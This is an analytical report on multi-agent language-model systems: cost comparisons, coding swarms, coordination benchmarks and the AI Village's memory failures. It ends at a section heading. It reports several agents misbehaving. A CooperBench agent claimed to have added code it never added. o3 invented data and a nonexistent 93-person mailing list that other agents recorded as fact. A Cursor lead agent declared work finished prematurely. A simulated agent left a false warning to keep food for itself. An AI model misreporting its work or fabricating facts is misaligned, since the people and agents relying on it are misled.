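In a discussion, *K* agents each write a message in each of *T* rounds, and from the second round on, each also reads the other agents' latest messages. In a single answer, the model writes a share *r* of the tokens and reads the rest. With five agents, two rounds and *r* = 0.5, the discussion uses as many tokens as 20 separate answers. With ten agents, it uses as many tokens as 65 separate answers.

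In tests on web development, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) finds that tokens per agent are lowest with about eight agents, but the total keeps rising as the group grows. A group of eight therefore doesn't use the fewest tokens for the task, and tokens per agent don't measure quality.

### Comparisons at equal budgets in 2026

Tran and Kiela gave a single agent and each of five kinds of group the same budget of thinking tokens, which exclude prompts and final answers. The questions, from the FRAMES and MuSiQue tests, required several linked facts. The closest comparison was with a pipeline in which a planner divides the question into steps, successive agents solve them, and another agent combines the results.

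With 500 thinking tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0% across four models, the pipeline 37.6% and a debate between two agents 38.0%. With 100 tokens, the pipeline and the debate scored 36.4% and 37.0%, well above the single agent's 29.0%, but a budget that small produced almost no useful reasoning from either a single agent or a group. At every budget above 100 tokens, the single agent was either the best or statistically indistinguishable from the best. Those differences are small, so the results are stronger evidence that the group doesn't help than that it does harm.

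Groups did better in some cases. On FRAMES with a budget of 500 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 60.0% alone and 66.0% in both the pipeline and the debate. Tran and Kiela attribute part of such gains to the way Google's interface controls budgets. A single Gemini agent produced far less visible reasoning than its budget allowed, while several calls together produced more, so equal budgets may not have meant equal amounts of thinking. The budget also left out prompts, which favours groups because the messages their agents read from one another weren't counted.

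Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited nine published studies for a similar problem: researchers often compare a group with a single answer from one agent. The group beat the single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of them the advantage disappeared when the agent could answer several times and a fixed rule, such as a majority vote, chose the result. Groups scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average than single agents with repeated answers or a matched budget. The other 70 advantages may still come from extra computation, because some of the repeated answers used fewer tokens than the group. The audit draws on studies such as those of Kim and colleagues and Tran and Kiela, so it does not independently confirm them.

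In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov instead fixed the information available to each group and let its token use vary, because they consider cost a property of the design. They had Claude Opus 4.6 agents forecast 100 events from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. They compared five arrangements with the same tools and prompt template: separate forecasts averaged together, debate, an orchestrator with specialists, a pipeline, and discussion until the forecasts converged. Web search was off. The pipeline used about 3.6 times as many tokens as the separate forecasts, and the orchestrated group about 3.2 times as many.

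The pair scored forecasts by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so a 70% forecast of an event that happens scores 0.3² = 0.09, and lower is better. They then separated calibration from discrimination. A forecaster is well calibrated if events it rates at 70% happen about 70% of the time, and discriminates well if it gives different probabilities to events that happen and events that don't. A forecaster that always states the average frequency is calibrated, but its forecasts don't help anyone tell which events will happen. The pair had predicted, for example, that discussing until everyone agreed would reduce discrimination by removing differences of opinion.

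The results went in the predicted direction for three of their five predictions, but no difference between two arrangements was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. By their own power analysis, they needed about 350 forecasts per arrangement to detect a difference of 0.02, and they had 100. None of the five arrangements was a single agent answering once, so the study can't show whether organising the work helps.

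### Separate searches and a swarm

Software security suits groups of agents because they can search different parts of the code for flaws at the same time. In August 2026, Anthropic compared two ways of doing this with its Claude Mythos Preview model. In one, independent agents each searched an assigned section of the code. In the other, a swarm of 45 agents searched 15 open-source projects. They chose where to look, shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings. A separate agent decided which of the swarm's findings were new and valid.

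The independent agents found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens, and the swarm found 266 using 27 million. About half of the swarm's finds lay outside the core directories to which Anthropic had confined the independent agents. The finds per million tokens are:

- independent agents: 21 / 6.5 ≈ 3.2
- the swarm, counting everything: 266 / 27 ≈ 9.9
- the swarm, counting only the core directories: about 133 / 27 ≈ 4.9.

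The correction reduces the swarm's advantage from about three times to about one and a half times. Anthropic calls the corrected rates comparable, which is reasonable given that the independent agents found only 21 flaws. If finds occur at random at a constant rate, that count is compatible with a true rate of about 2.0 to 4.9 flaws per million tokens.

But the corrected figure may understate the swarm's rate. It leaves out the flaws found outside the core directories but still counts the tokens used to find them. If the swarm used half its tokens on those searches, its rate within the core directories was again about 9.9. Anthropic does not say how the tokens were divided.

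The swarm found 266 flaws, 254 of which the independent agents missed. The other 12 appeared in both sets, and Anthropic takes this small overlap as a sign that the methods complement each other. However, those 12 are more than half of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found, so the independent search added nine that the swarm had missed.

The experiment does not show how much of this came from communication. Agents in the swarm built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, but they could also search where they liked. Running 45 agents with the same freedom but no forum would separate the two effects. Individual failures also do less harm in this task than in writing a program whose parts depend on each other, because an agent that misses a flaw does not spoil another agent's work.

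### More agents and lower accuracy in the Flag Game

A larger group of agents can hold more evidence and still be less accurate. In *Flag Game*, Pavlova and Tanaka (2026) studied why in a small experiment. They showed each agent a random piece of a hidden national flag and asked the group to name the country. In the main version, all agents ran on GPT-4o and talked in pairs, with one telling the other its guess. Each agent remembered at most eight messages.

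Accuracy, measured as the average share of agents that named the right country at the end, rose with group size up to 16 agents and then fell. In one run with the French flag, the group of 4 had too little evidence, the group of 16 agreed on France, and the group of 64 split between France and Peru. A piece of flag showing only white and red fits both countries, because France's flag has blue, white and red stripes and Peru's has red, white and red.

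Pavlova and Tanaka distinguish two types of failure. In wrong agreement, at least 85% of the agents choose the same wrong country. In polarisation, no country reaches 85% and at least two have 25% or more. As groups grew, wrong agreement became rarer and polarisation more common, so the falling accuracy reflects a change in the type of failure. If the correct answer is France, and 60% of the agents say France and 40% say Peru, the group's accuracy is 60%, but a majority vote would still give the right answer.

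When every agent could see all the others' guesses, instructions to give more weight to social evidence raised accuracy from 54% to 81%. When agents talked in pairs, such instructions helped only up to a point, because an agent that relied too much on its partner could spread a mistake. Teams of eight that mixed GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 did better than teams of either model alone. The two models were about equally accurate on their own but made different kinds of mistakes.

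The game does not test groups against single agents at equal cost, and larger groups also had more rounds of conversation. Pavlova and Tanaka warn against applying its results directly to working swarms. The peak at 16 agents is specific to this game. Kim and colleagues found different limits when they varied group size up to nine, and the small Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents.

### Training agents to work together

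Most of these groups follow prompts that people wrote. According to Epoch AI, the instructions for Anthropic's research assistant specify how many subagents to start. Epoch AI expects developers to replace such rules with training in which models learn when to start other agents and how to divide the work. It cites as a precedent the prompt "let's think step by step", which became unnecessary once developers trained models to reason at length. The article is a forecast and does not compare trained and prompted groups at equal budgets.

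Training could teach an orchestrator when to keep a task to itself, so that the group need not do worse than a single agent. An orchestrator that recognised a PlanCraft task as sequential could avoid most of the 50.3% loss, though making that decision would use some tokens. It could also learn to write better messages. But when one agent can already use all the material well, even perfect messages give the group no extra information.

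Anderson reports orchestrator training at OpenAI, which suggests that developers are moving in this direction, and training modestly reduced coordination failures in the small models tested with Cemri and colleagues' taxonomy. Neither case shows whether a trained group beats a single agent at the same cost. A fair test would have to give the single agent as much additional training and as many tokens as the group.

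## Swarms of coding agents building one program

Unlike agents that search for security flaws, agents that write one program together have to decide who changes what and make their changes work together. In August 2026, Anthropic described an experiment in which each swarm of agents built a text-based open-world fantasy game that runs in a web browser.

### Anthropic's game-building experiment

Each agent worked on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer where it could write and run code. The agents in a swarm shared a forum and a repository, which holds the program's files and the history of changes to them. Anthropic let each swarm run for 12 hours and varied its model and its size, from 10 to 80 agents. It also tried three prompts:

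- The basic prompt told the agents to form teams and work with each other.
- A second prompt prescribed the teams, such as core programming, artistic direction and play testing.
- A third made one agent the chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it.

In a project of this kind, each agent makes its changes on a branch, a separate line of development, and then opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge them into the common version of the program. Git, the most widely used version control program, merges two sets of changes automatically if they affect different lines. If one agent has set the player's starting health to 80 and another has set the same line to 120, Git reports a merge conflict, and an agent or a person has to choose between them. A merge without conflicts can still break the program, for example if one agent renames a function while another, in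 a different file, adds a call to it under the old name.

As the swarm grew, agents running the two oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, merged a much smaller share of their requests. In swarms of 80, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 requests and Opus 4.6 opened 980, or about 11 and 12 per agent, but few reached the common version. The requests often conflicted with each other, and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Sonnet 5 merged most of the requests they opened.

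Some decline is expected as a swarm grows, because each request has more others it could conflict with. If, for illustration, any two open requests had a 2% chance of conflicting, a request would avoid conflict with 9 others 83% of the time (0.98⁹), but with 79 others only 20% of the time (0.98⁷⁹). A large swarm therefore needs either a lower chance of conflict between any two requests or agents that resolve conflicts when they occur.

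The three prompts made little difference. A likely reason is that they gave agents titles but left their tools unchanged. The chief executive had the same forum and repository as everyone else, and the software still let two subordinates edit the same file.

All the games were bad, whatever the model or prompt. They ran at speeds unsuited to people, their interfaces were inscrutable, and they were very hard to learn. Anthropic blames the models' poor taste in games. It reports no run in which a single agent built the same game, so the experiment can't show how much of the poor quality came from coordination. Merge rates measure only whether the agents combined their changes.

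### Merging well by working apart

Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mainly by staying out of each other's files. Anthropic measured this with a code-sharing score. If an agent wrote a fraction *w* of a file, other agents wrote 1 − *w*. The agent's score is the average of 1 − *w* over its files, with each file weighted by *w*:

score = Σ *w*(1 − *w*) / Σ *w*

An agent that wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another therefore scores

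(0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.18.

An agent whose files contain nobody else's code scores 0, and one that wrote a tenth of each of ten files scores 0.9.

With Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, the median agent had written most of the code in its own files. Programmers often divide a program into modules to work separately, so a low score can be a sign of good design, but it can also be a sign of a swarm that avoids joint work. Separate files still depend on each other. If one agent's combat code expects a sword's damage as a number and another agent's inventory code stores it as a word such as "heavy", their files can merge without a conflict and the game will still fail.

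Sonnet 5 was the only model that combined relatively high code sharing with a high merge rate. Its agents changed files that others were also changing and still got their work into the common version, which is better evidence of coordination than high sharing alone. Two agents that kept overwriting parts of each other's files would also score high on sharing.

### Identical agents make identical choices

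In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents created a branch with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". (MVP stands for minimum viable product, the simplest usable version.) The agents had the same model and nearly the same context, so they tended to make the same choice. They are unlikely to have copied each other, because they all started at the same time. In a fiction workshop, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although nobody had suggested a subject.

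A short calculation shows what such preferences cost when agents choose their own tasks. If *n* agents choose independently, and each picks task *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, the expected number of tasks that at least one agent takes is

Σ [1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ].

For 30 agents and 30 tasks, this gives:

- if every task is equally likely: 30 × [1 − (29/30)³⁰] ≈ 19 tasks
- if one task has 60% of the probability and the other 29 share the rest equally: 1 + 29 × [1 − (1 − 0.4/29)³⁰] ≈ 11 tasks.

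Assigning each agent one task in advance would cover all 30 tasks. If the agents had no common preference, 11 tasks would still go untouched by chance, and the common preference leaves about eight more untouched. The 60% matches the share of agents that used the same branch name, but a common name does not prove that those 18 agents did the same work. Later choices may also vary more because each agent's context fills with different events.

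Agents sometimes duplicate work even when they can communicate. When Anthropic told a swarm to work together and asked each agent to create something impressive, more than half of the agents built either ray tracers, which compute images by following rays of light, or compilers that can compile their own code. Those with similar projects ran into similar failures, though they could have warned each other.

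Identical choices can do more damage when agents compete for something scarce. In another Anthropic experiment, agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity and had no other means of coordinating. They wrote background programs that sent requests 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. A single agent might gain by sending requests more often, but when all of them do, none gains an advantage and the requests flood the system. Each agent was trying to get its own jobs accepted, so the failure was partly a conflict of interest as well as miscoordination.

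Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on a protocol, but whether they would use it depends on their prompts and on the model's tendency to cooperate. Computer networks often use a simpler rule that needs no discussion. After each failed attempt, the sender waits a random time, and the range of possible waits doubles each time.

### Two agents with overlapping features

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes the solo baseline that the game experiment lacks. It has 652 tasks based on 12 open-source libraries. In each task, two agents start from the same version of a library, and each has to add a different feature. They can send each other messages at any time but can't see each other's code. Software then merges their changes and runs the tests for both features.

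The two features in each task are compatible, and the researchers wrote joint solutions to confirm it. But in 77.3% of tasks, the researchers' separate solutions for the two features conflict. So the agents usually can't solve the problem by working in different files, as the Opus 4.8 swarms did.

Pairs of agents running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 25% of tasks, about half the rate of a single agent that had to add both features. Across all five models, the average drop in success was about 30%. The drop was smaller for the weaker Qwen models, but they rarely succeeded even when working alone. Each agent could take up to 100 actions, and raising this limit did not improve results, so the limit does not explain why pairs did worse.

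In a smaller test with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline is unavoidable because each added agent brings another feature that can fail. If each feature succeeded independently at the rate implied by the pairs (√0.686 ≈ 83%), all three would succeed 57% of the time and all four 47%. The measured rates are lower, which suggests interactions among the agents reduce success further, although the sample is small.

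Messages took up as much as 20% of the agents' steps. They reduced merge conflicts but had no significant effect on success. Khatua and colleagues' explanation is that agents can agree on where to edit without agreeing on what the code should do. In one failed run, the agents agreed on which lines each would change but never discussed the values their code should use. Conflicts occurred in 29.4% of runs where an agent sent a plan in its first turn and 51.5% of other runs. The difference appeared at seven of eight difficulty levels, but agents that plan early may have fewer conflicts for other reasons.

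The researchers also read 50 failed runs to find the causes:

| Cause | What happened | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | An agent knew its partner's plan but worked as if the partner's code would not exist | 42% |
| Commitment | An agent did not do what it had promised | 32% |
| Communication | The agents did not exchange the necessary information, for example because a question went unanswered | 26% |

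In one run, an agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported that it had done so, but the merged program did not contain the check. The partner couldn't see the other agent's branch and could only take the claim on trust. Khatua and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that models find such trust difficult because developers train them to be cautious about claims they can't verify. The models they used are older than most of those in Anthropic's game experiment, so 25% may understate what current pairs can do.

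### Claims and locks

One remedy is to let agents choose their own tasks but make them claim each task before starting. Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, tried this first. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin, January 2026) describes how agents with equal status recorded their tasks in a shared file. Before changing the file, an agent had to take a lock, which gave it the sole right to write there. Some agents held the lock for too long or forgot to release it, and others changed the file without it. Even when the lock worked, 20 agents slowed to the output of two or three because most of them were waiting.

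Cursor then let every agent read the file freely but rejected an agent's change if the file had changed since that agent last read it. This was simpler and more robust, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks, made small, safe changes, and took no responsibility for the project as a whole.

Claims worked better in a February 2026 project by Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents running on Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into processor instructions. To claim a task, an agent added a small file named after it, such as "parse_if_statement.txt", to a common folder. If two agents claimed the same task, Git forced the second to choose another. The agents had no orchestrator and no other way to message each other.

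Cursor's lock covered the whole task list, which every agent needed, so an agent that forgot to release it could hold up all the others. Carlini's agents locked individual tasks, so a forgotten lock would leave one task undone while the rest of the work continued. Git also enforced their claims on tasks, whereas Cursor's agents had to follow the locking procedure themselves.

In two weeks, Carlini's agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler for just under $20,000. It could build the Linux operating system for three types of processor, though it relied on an existing compiler for one part of the x86 build. It passed 99% of most compiler test suites, but the programs it produced ran inefficiently. *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) relays a review by Chris Lattner, the creator of the LLVM compiler tools, who was generally impressed.

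### Random choice

Claiming tasks worked while Carlini's agents had hundreds of separate failing tests to choose from. It stopped helping when they tried to compile the Linux kernel, because that was one large task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes. The agents couldn't claim different bugs because the next one appeared only after the first was fixed.

Carlini used random choice to create separate tasks:

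1. A test program compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC, an established compiler. It compiled the rest with the agents' compiler.
2. If the kernel worked, the problem lay outside the files that the agents' compiler had handled.
3. If it failed, the test program recompiled some of those files with GCC to narrow down the cause.

The agents could then find and fix different bugs in different files. Later, they also had to look for pairs of files that worked separately but failed together, which a search for single faulty files would miss.

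Random choice works best when there are many more tasks than agents. By the formula used for the 30 tasks, 30 agents choosing uniformly among 300 tasks would cover about 29 of them, compared with 19 if there were 30. The software should assign the tasks at random, because agents that choose for themselves may fall back on the preferences that led 18 of 30 to the same branch name. The agents in Carlini's account usually picked the "next most obvious" problem.

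### Planners and workers

Cursor eventually stopped having agents claim tasks and had planners assign them instead. A planner explores the code, creates tasks, and can start subplanners that are each responsible for part of the project. Workers carry out the tasks in their own copies of the repository, without communicating with each other, and report back to the planner that assigned the task. Because the list of tasks is not fixed at the outset, planners can respond to what the workers find. Using an early version of this system, hundreds of workers wrote more than a million lines of code for a web browser in about a week.

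The design took several attempts, which Lin recounts in *Towards self-driving codebases*. When one lead agent had to plan, review and merge all the work, it began to pause at random, do workers' tasks itself and declare the project finished too early. Cursor also removed an integrator that all finished work had to pass through, because it became a bottleneck for hundreds of workers. Requiring every commit (a saved set of changes) to be free of errors failed too, because many agents rushed to repair the same small mistake and got in each other's way. Cursor decided to accept a low, steady rate of errors and correct them before release.

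These planners appear to have helped more than the chief executive in Anthropic's games. Cursor built the separation of roles into the software, while Anthropic only described it in a prompt. The models and tasks also differed, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference mattered.

Assignment can move duplication up to the planners. In Cursor's older swarm, two planners that were unaware of each other sometimes designed the same component in different ways. The company redesigned the swarm and tested both versions in July 2026, as Lin reports in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*. Each had to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual, without access to the original code or the internet. The changes included the following:

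- Planners made design decisions themselves and ensured that no two subplanners decided the same question.
- Agents recorded decisions in shared documents, and an agent reconciled any contradictions.
- A neutral agent resolved merge conflicts, because workers tended to overwrite the other agent's change or abandon their own.
- When a file grew too large, the software blocked new changes until an outside agent had split it.

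| Runs with Grok 4.5 | Old swarm | New swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Under two hours, then paused | Four hours |
| Merge conflicts | More than 70,000 | Fewer than 1,000 |
| Conflicts in the most contested file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Packages of code | 54, including three for SQL | 9 |

The old swarm made about 68,000 commits, with roughly one conflict per commit. It committed about 70 times as fast as the new swarm, so the new swarm would have made around 1,900 commits in four hours if its pace was steady. Fewer than 1,000 conflicts would then mean at most about one for every two commits. Much of the fall in conflicts may therefore come from making fewer commits, and conflicts per commit may have fallen much less. The smaller number of packages is more direct evidence that the planners duplicated less work.

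All four combinations of models in the new swarm eventually passed the entire test suite. But Cursor was assessing its own product. It also changed many things at once, so the results don't show which change mattered most. Cursor also ran swarms in which Opus 4.8 or Fable 5 did both the planning and the workers' tasks, but graded those runs only informally. According to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*, the swarm running entirely on Opus 4.8 cost $5,153, while the one that used Opus 4.8 for planning and the cheaper Composer 2.5 for the workers cost $1,339. The Decoder attributes the cost gap between worker models almost entirely to their prices.

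### Auctions

An auction would assign tasks based on agents' bids, as in the contract net protocol of 1980. Suppose agent A has just edited the part of a program that reads queries. It might need 2,000 tokens to fix a bug there and 6,000 to fix one in the storage code, while agent B would need 6,000 for either. Giving A the first bug and B the second takes 8,000 tokens, compared with 12,000 the other way round. The bids reflect what each agent already has in its context, information which a central planner may not have.

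At the start of a run, identical agents have nearly the same context and would make nearly the same bids, so the auction would have to break ties some other way. The bids would also depend on the agents' own estimates, and the pairs in CooperBench made false claims even about work they had supposedly finished. None of these coding projects used an auction, so they provide no evidence on whether better assignments would justify the tokens used for bidding.

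### Tasks that need simultaneous action

Dividing the work does not solve every coordination problem, because some tasks require agents to act together. Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026) test this in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* with ALEM, a survival game in which teams of three explore, mine, build and fight. In a handover task, one agent starts the work and another must finish it within a short time. In the strictest joint tasks, the agents earn a reward only if they act on the same target in the same step.

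The 13 models averaged about 6% of the maximum reward. On the strictest joint tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 18% of the available reward, and the next-best models earned 9%. Handovers were easier because the second agent had some time to respond. Three of the researchers played the hardest setting as a team. They earned 22.1% of the total reward after 455 of 10,000 possible steps, compared with 15.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

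Models that did well on the game's ordinary tasks did not always coordinate well. In the hardest setting, GPT-5.4 earned 11.8% of the reward for ordinary tasks, second only to Gemini, but 4.2% of the reward for coordination. Gemma 4 26B, a smaller model, earned 5.9% for ordinary tasks and 9.5% for coordination.

Messages mattered more here than in CooperBench. Without them, Gemini's coordination score fell from 17.5% to 5.3%, and Gemma 4 31B's fell from 8.8% to 3.8%. One explanation is that a short message can settle most of what a joint action requires, such as who should act, where and when, while two programmers may agree on all of that and still write incompatible code.

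Six teams that mixed models scored 3.3 percentage points lower on coordination than the average of the same models in uniform teams. In the Flag Game, mixing models had improved accuracy because the models made different mistakes. The similarity that leads identical agents to duplicate work may help them predict each other when they have to act together, but six teams are too few to establish this.

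### Explicit commitments

Another possible remedy for the broken promises in CooperBench is to make agents state their commitments in a form that software can check. *GenCoord* (Zhu, Yuan et al., 2026) tried this with two agents in Minecraft. In one task, agent A knows that a customer wants a crafting table, while agent B knows which of them must make it. A should hand over planks if B has to make the table, or the finished table if A has to make it.

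Each proposal states, in a compact code, what the sender will do and what it wants its partner to do. The software checks that the two agents' plans are compatible before it creates a commitment. Agent A must then deliver the goods to agent B, but B doesn't have to do the remaining work until the software confirms that B received them. An agent therefore can't meet its commitment just by claiming to have delivered something, as the agent in CooperBench did with a check that was missing.

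The compact code mainly saved time and tokens. With a small model that Zhu and colleagues had trained, agents completed all 128 test tasks using either the code or free-form messages, but the code reduced the median time to reach a commitment by 68.2%. With a larger DeepSeek model, agents succeeded in all 768 trials using the code and in 766 using dialogue, but dialogue produced 2.8 times as many tokens.

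Committing to several steps at once raised the agents' success rate from 91.3% to 98.1% on types of task that the small model had not seen in training, even though this version of the model was trained on fewer examples. It also reduced the number of decisions per task by about a third. However, the surroundings in these tasks did not change, so the test did not measure the drawbacks of having to revise a long commitment when conditions change.

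Agents can also commit to the wrong work. In one experiment, Zhu and colleagues deliberately gave the DeepSeek model the wrong information about which agent should do the crafting. The agents fulfilled all 403 commitments they formed but did not complete the original task in any of the 480 trials. The checks can detect broken commitments, but a swarm also needs a reliable way to decide which commitments its agents should make.

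## The AI Village and the problem of shared memory

Coding agents can test much of what they share, because a wrong change often breaks the program. Agents that organise an event or write to charities share notes in ordinary prose, and a false note produces no error message. The AI Village, a public experiment by the non-profit AI Digest, has more than a year of records of what happens to such notes.

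AI Digest started the AI Village in April 2025 with four agents running two hours a day. By August 2026, when Kozobarich described it in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, it had 27 agents running eight hours a day. The agents run on models from several companies, and each has its own computer with internet access. They share a group chat, Google documents and code repositories. Every week or so, AI Digest gives them a new goal, such as raising money for charity or running competing online shops. Its staff rarely intervene after that.

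The Village's records show how failures happen but not how often working in a group causes them, because the models, goals and number of agents keep changing and there is no baseline of agents working alone. The Village's software is probably not the main cause of the failures. AI Digest ran a second copy of Claude Opus 4.5 in different agent software for four months and noticed no major difference in competence, though it reports no measurements.

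### The memory cycle

The agents' history is far too long for a context window, so each agent keeps a memory file. The cycle, which Binksmith explains in *How the AI Village works*, has five steps:

1. The software builds a prompt from the agent's instructions and goal, its memory file, and recent messages and actions.
2. The agent chooses one action, such as a click or a chat message. The software carries it out and adds the result to the next prompt.
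3. After about 40 actions, the agent consolidates. It writes down what it wants to remember, and the software appends this to the memory file.
4. If the file is now too long, the agent rewrites it in a shorter form.
5. A new session begins with the updated memory file.

Detail can disappear at step 3, when the agent leaves something out of its notes, and again at every rewrite. The agent can recover some of it with a search tool, which passes a question to another model that reads the full chat for the relevant dates. But the agent will only search if it realises something is missing.

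A single agent with the same memory cycle would also forget things. Forgetting becomes a coordination failure when other agents repeat the lost work, or when they rely on a note without knowing what its writer left out.

### Forgotten work

On 16 May 2025, the agents set out to write an interactive story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. Gemini 2.5 Pro made pictures for the story with an image generator. It tried to share one by pasting it into the chat as text, which the software cut off, and then e-mailed one to the other agents, who ignored it. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, Gemini then gave up and forgot that the pictures existed. The other agents used much cruder ones, and the staff found Gemini's on its drive after the event. Part of the problem was poor communication between the agents, but a note in Gemini's memory file could have prompted it to try again.

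Agents also forget what resources they have. Binksmith reports that an agent sometimes drops its Twitter account from its memory and never posts again.

### Conclusions that lose their doubts

A summary can also keep a conclusion and drop the reasons to doubt it, for example by shortening "o3 mentioned a mailing list, but nobody has opened it" to "We have a mailing list". Kozobarich observes that agents often catch such errors within a session, because they can compare a claim with their log of actions. After several summaries, only the claim is left, and agents can no longer check it this way.

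If each summary keeps a caveat with probability 0.9, the caveat survives ten summaries with probability 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35. If each summary keeps the conclusion with probability 0.98, the conclusion survives with probability 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82. If the two losses are independent, the memory file ends up with the conclusion but not the caveat in just over half of cases (0.82 × 0.65 ≈ 0.53). These probabilities are illustrative, but a conclusion is more likely to survive than its caveat whenever each summary is more likely to drop the caveat.

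OpenAI's o3 often made up placeholder data, such as a name and password when it got stuck setting up a Twitter account. In *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, Tekofsky suspects that o3 later forgot such data was invented because its memory no longer included that detail. She found that o3 invented data and forgot it was fake far more than the other models did, but she gives no counts.

The best-documented case comes from the preparations for the story event. In June 2025, o3 referred to a mailing list of 93 people that did not exist and told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file and made an empty one with "93" in its name. All four agents then tried for four days to recover the list, although several people told them it had never existed. Claude Opus 4 tried to rebuild it from its mailbox and produced a list of the agents and the help desk.

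AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* (2025) includes a staff message from 13 June about a closely related error, in which the agents believed they had lost responses to their sign-up form. The staff member told them that one agent had probably invented the responses and that all the agents had then recorded them in memory.

The agents' memories of the list all came from o3, but to any one agent, the others' memories would look like independent confirmation. The empty file made the claim even more believable. A vote among the agents would not have helped, since they all made the same mistake.

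AI Digest found that o3 made up more information than the other agents, so newer models may start fewer such errors. But the other agents' tendency to record another agent's claim as fact was just as necessary for this error to spread.

### Guides that nobody read

The agents respond to their unreliable memories by writing more. Kozobarich found that they had written handoff notes to their future selves, guides for new agents and documents about lessons learned. But the agents didn't direct newcomers to the guides, and they later rediscovered lessons they had already written down.

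The memory file is part of every prompt, but a guide in a repository affects an agent only if the agent opens it. The agent first has to know or suspect that the guide exists, and the only reference to the guide may be gone from its memory. Each new guide also makes the right one harder to find.

Even a note that an agent sees in every session may not change what it does. On 25 May 2026, AI Digest gave the agents the goal of improving their memory. Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed the previous week, in which it had sent duplicate feedback to other agents despite a rule in its memory to check for its own earlier messages. AI Digest's *Improve your memory!* (2026) quotes the model's diagnosis that "rules in memory don't run themselves".

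GPT-5.5 responded with a script meant to block duplicate messages by requiring the sender to fill in four fields first. But AI Digest had told the agents they couldn't change the Village's software, so an agent presumably still had to remember to run the script. By contrast, the software enforced the planners' rules in Cursor's coding swarm.

Several agents also moved most of their notes to outside repositories. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cut its memory from about 18,000 words to 823, which freed space in its context window but meant it had to remember to open the rest of its notes. Another agent's scanner found more than 118 items in ten repositories. According to the model-written summary of the day, the agents put much effort into building memory systems instead of using them for work. That criticism is harsh, since it covers a single day when memory was the goal, but Kozobarich's later account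 suggests that the agents still rarely used their records.

### Notes that outlive their writers

*TerraLingua* (2026), from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, studies written records in a simulated world. Agents move around a grid, collect energy, reproduce and die after a limited lifespan. They can leave texts, which the researchers call artifacts, for others to read and modify. Since the models' parameters don't change, a new generation can build on an earlier one's discoveries only through conversation and these texts.

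The researchers take three conditions for cumulative culture from earlier work on human societies. Individuals have to pass on knowledge accurately, keep useful changes, and continue to improve on them. In Kozobarich's reading of the results, artifacts kept information stable across generations when other agents read, modified and combined them, but added little to collective memory when successors ignored them.

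Agents can also reuse false information. Cognizant's *What Happens When AI Agents Build Societies* (2026) describes an agent that left others a false warning to keep food for itself. The researchers relied on language models to interpret the agents' behaviour and the history of the artifacts, so their conclusions depend partly on those interpretations. The comparison with the Village is also loose, because agents in TerraLingua needed information about food to survive, while a Village agent can ignore a guide and carry on.

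In another artifact, an agent recorded that it was "at step 3, moving west". The text stayed in the world after the agent had moved on. It included the writer's name and the time, so a later reader could tell that it was out of date, but many notes in a shared store lack both.

### Two agents and one file

Shared memory can fail even if no agent forgets or invents anything. Designers of databases and other distributed systems, in which several computers work on common data, have dealt with such failures for decades. The simplest is the lost update. Suppose that two agents maintain a guest list with eight names:

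1. Agent A reads the file and sees eight names.
2. Agent B reads the same eight names.
3. A adds Maria and saves a file with nine names.
4. B adds Tom to the eight names it read and saves its own file with nine names, replacing A's.

The file has nine names instead of ten because Maria's is missing. Both agents received confirmation that their save had succeeded, so neither has a reason to check. *S-Bus* (2026) reproduced this with four agents writing to the same entry at the same time. When the latest save always replaced earlier ones, agents silently overwrote each other's changes in all 20 trials. The test was built to provoke collisions, so it shows that updates can be lost this way but not how often this happens in practice.

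Agents are more exposed to lost updates than ordinary programs because a model may think for minutes between reading a file and saving it. Suppose this gap lasts two minutes and every other agent saves the same file once an hour, at random times. The chance that another agent saves the file during the gap is about 3% with one other agent and 58% (1 − e^(−26 × 2/60)) with 26 others, as in a village of 27.

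The standard remedy is a version check, like the one Cursor used for its coding agents' task list. The store rejects B's save because the file has changed since B read it, so B has to reread the file before adding Tom.

It is hard to tell how many updates the Village has lost. In its timeline, AI Digest records corrupted documents and duplicate folders in the week from 29 September 2025, but says the agents may have caused these problems themselves.

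### Stale reads, contradictions and lost sources

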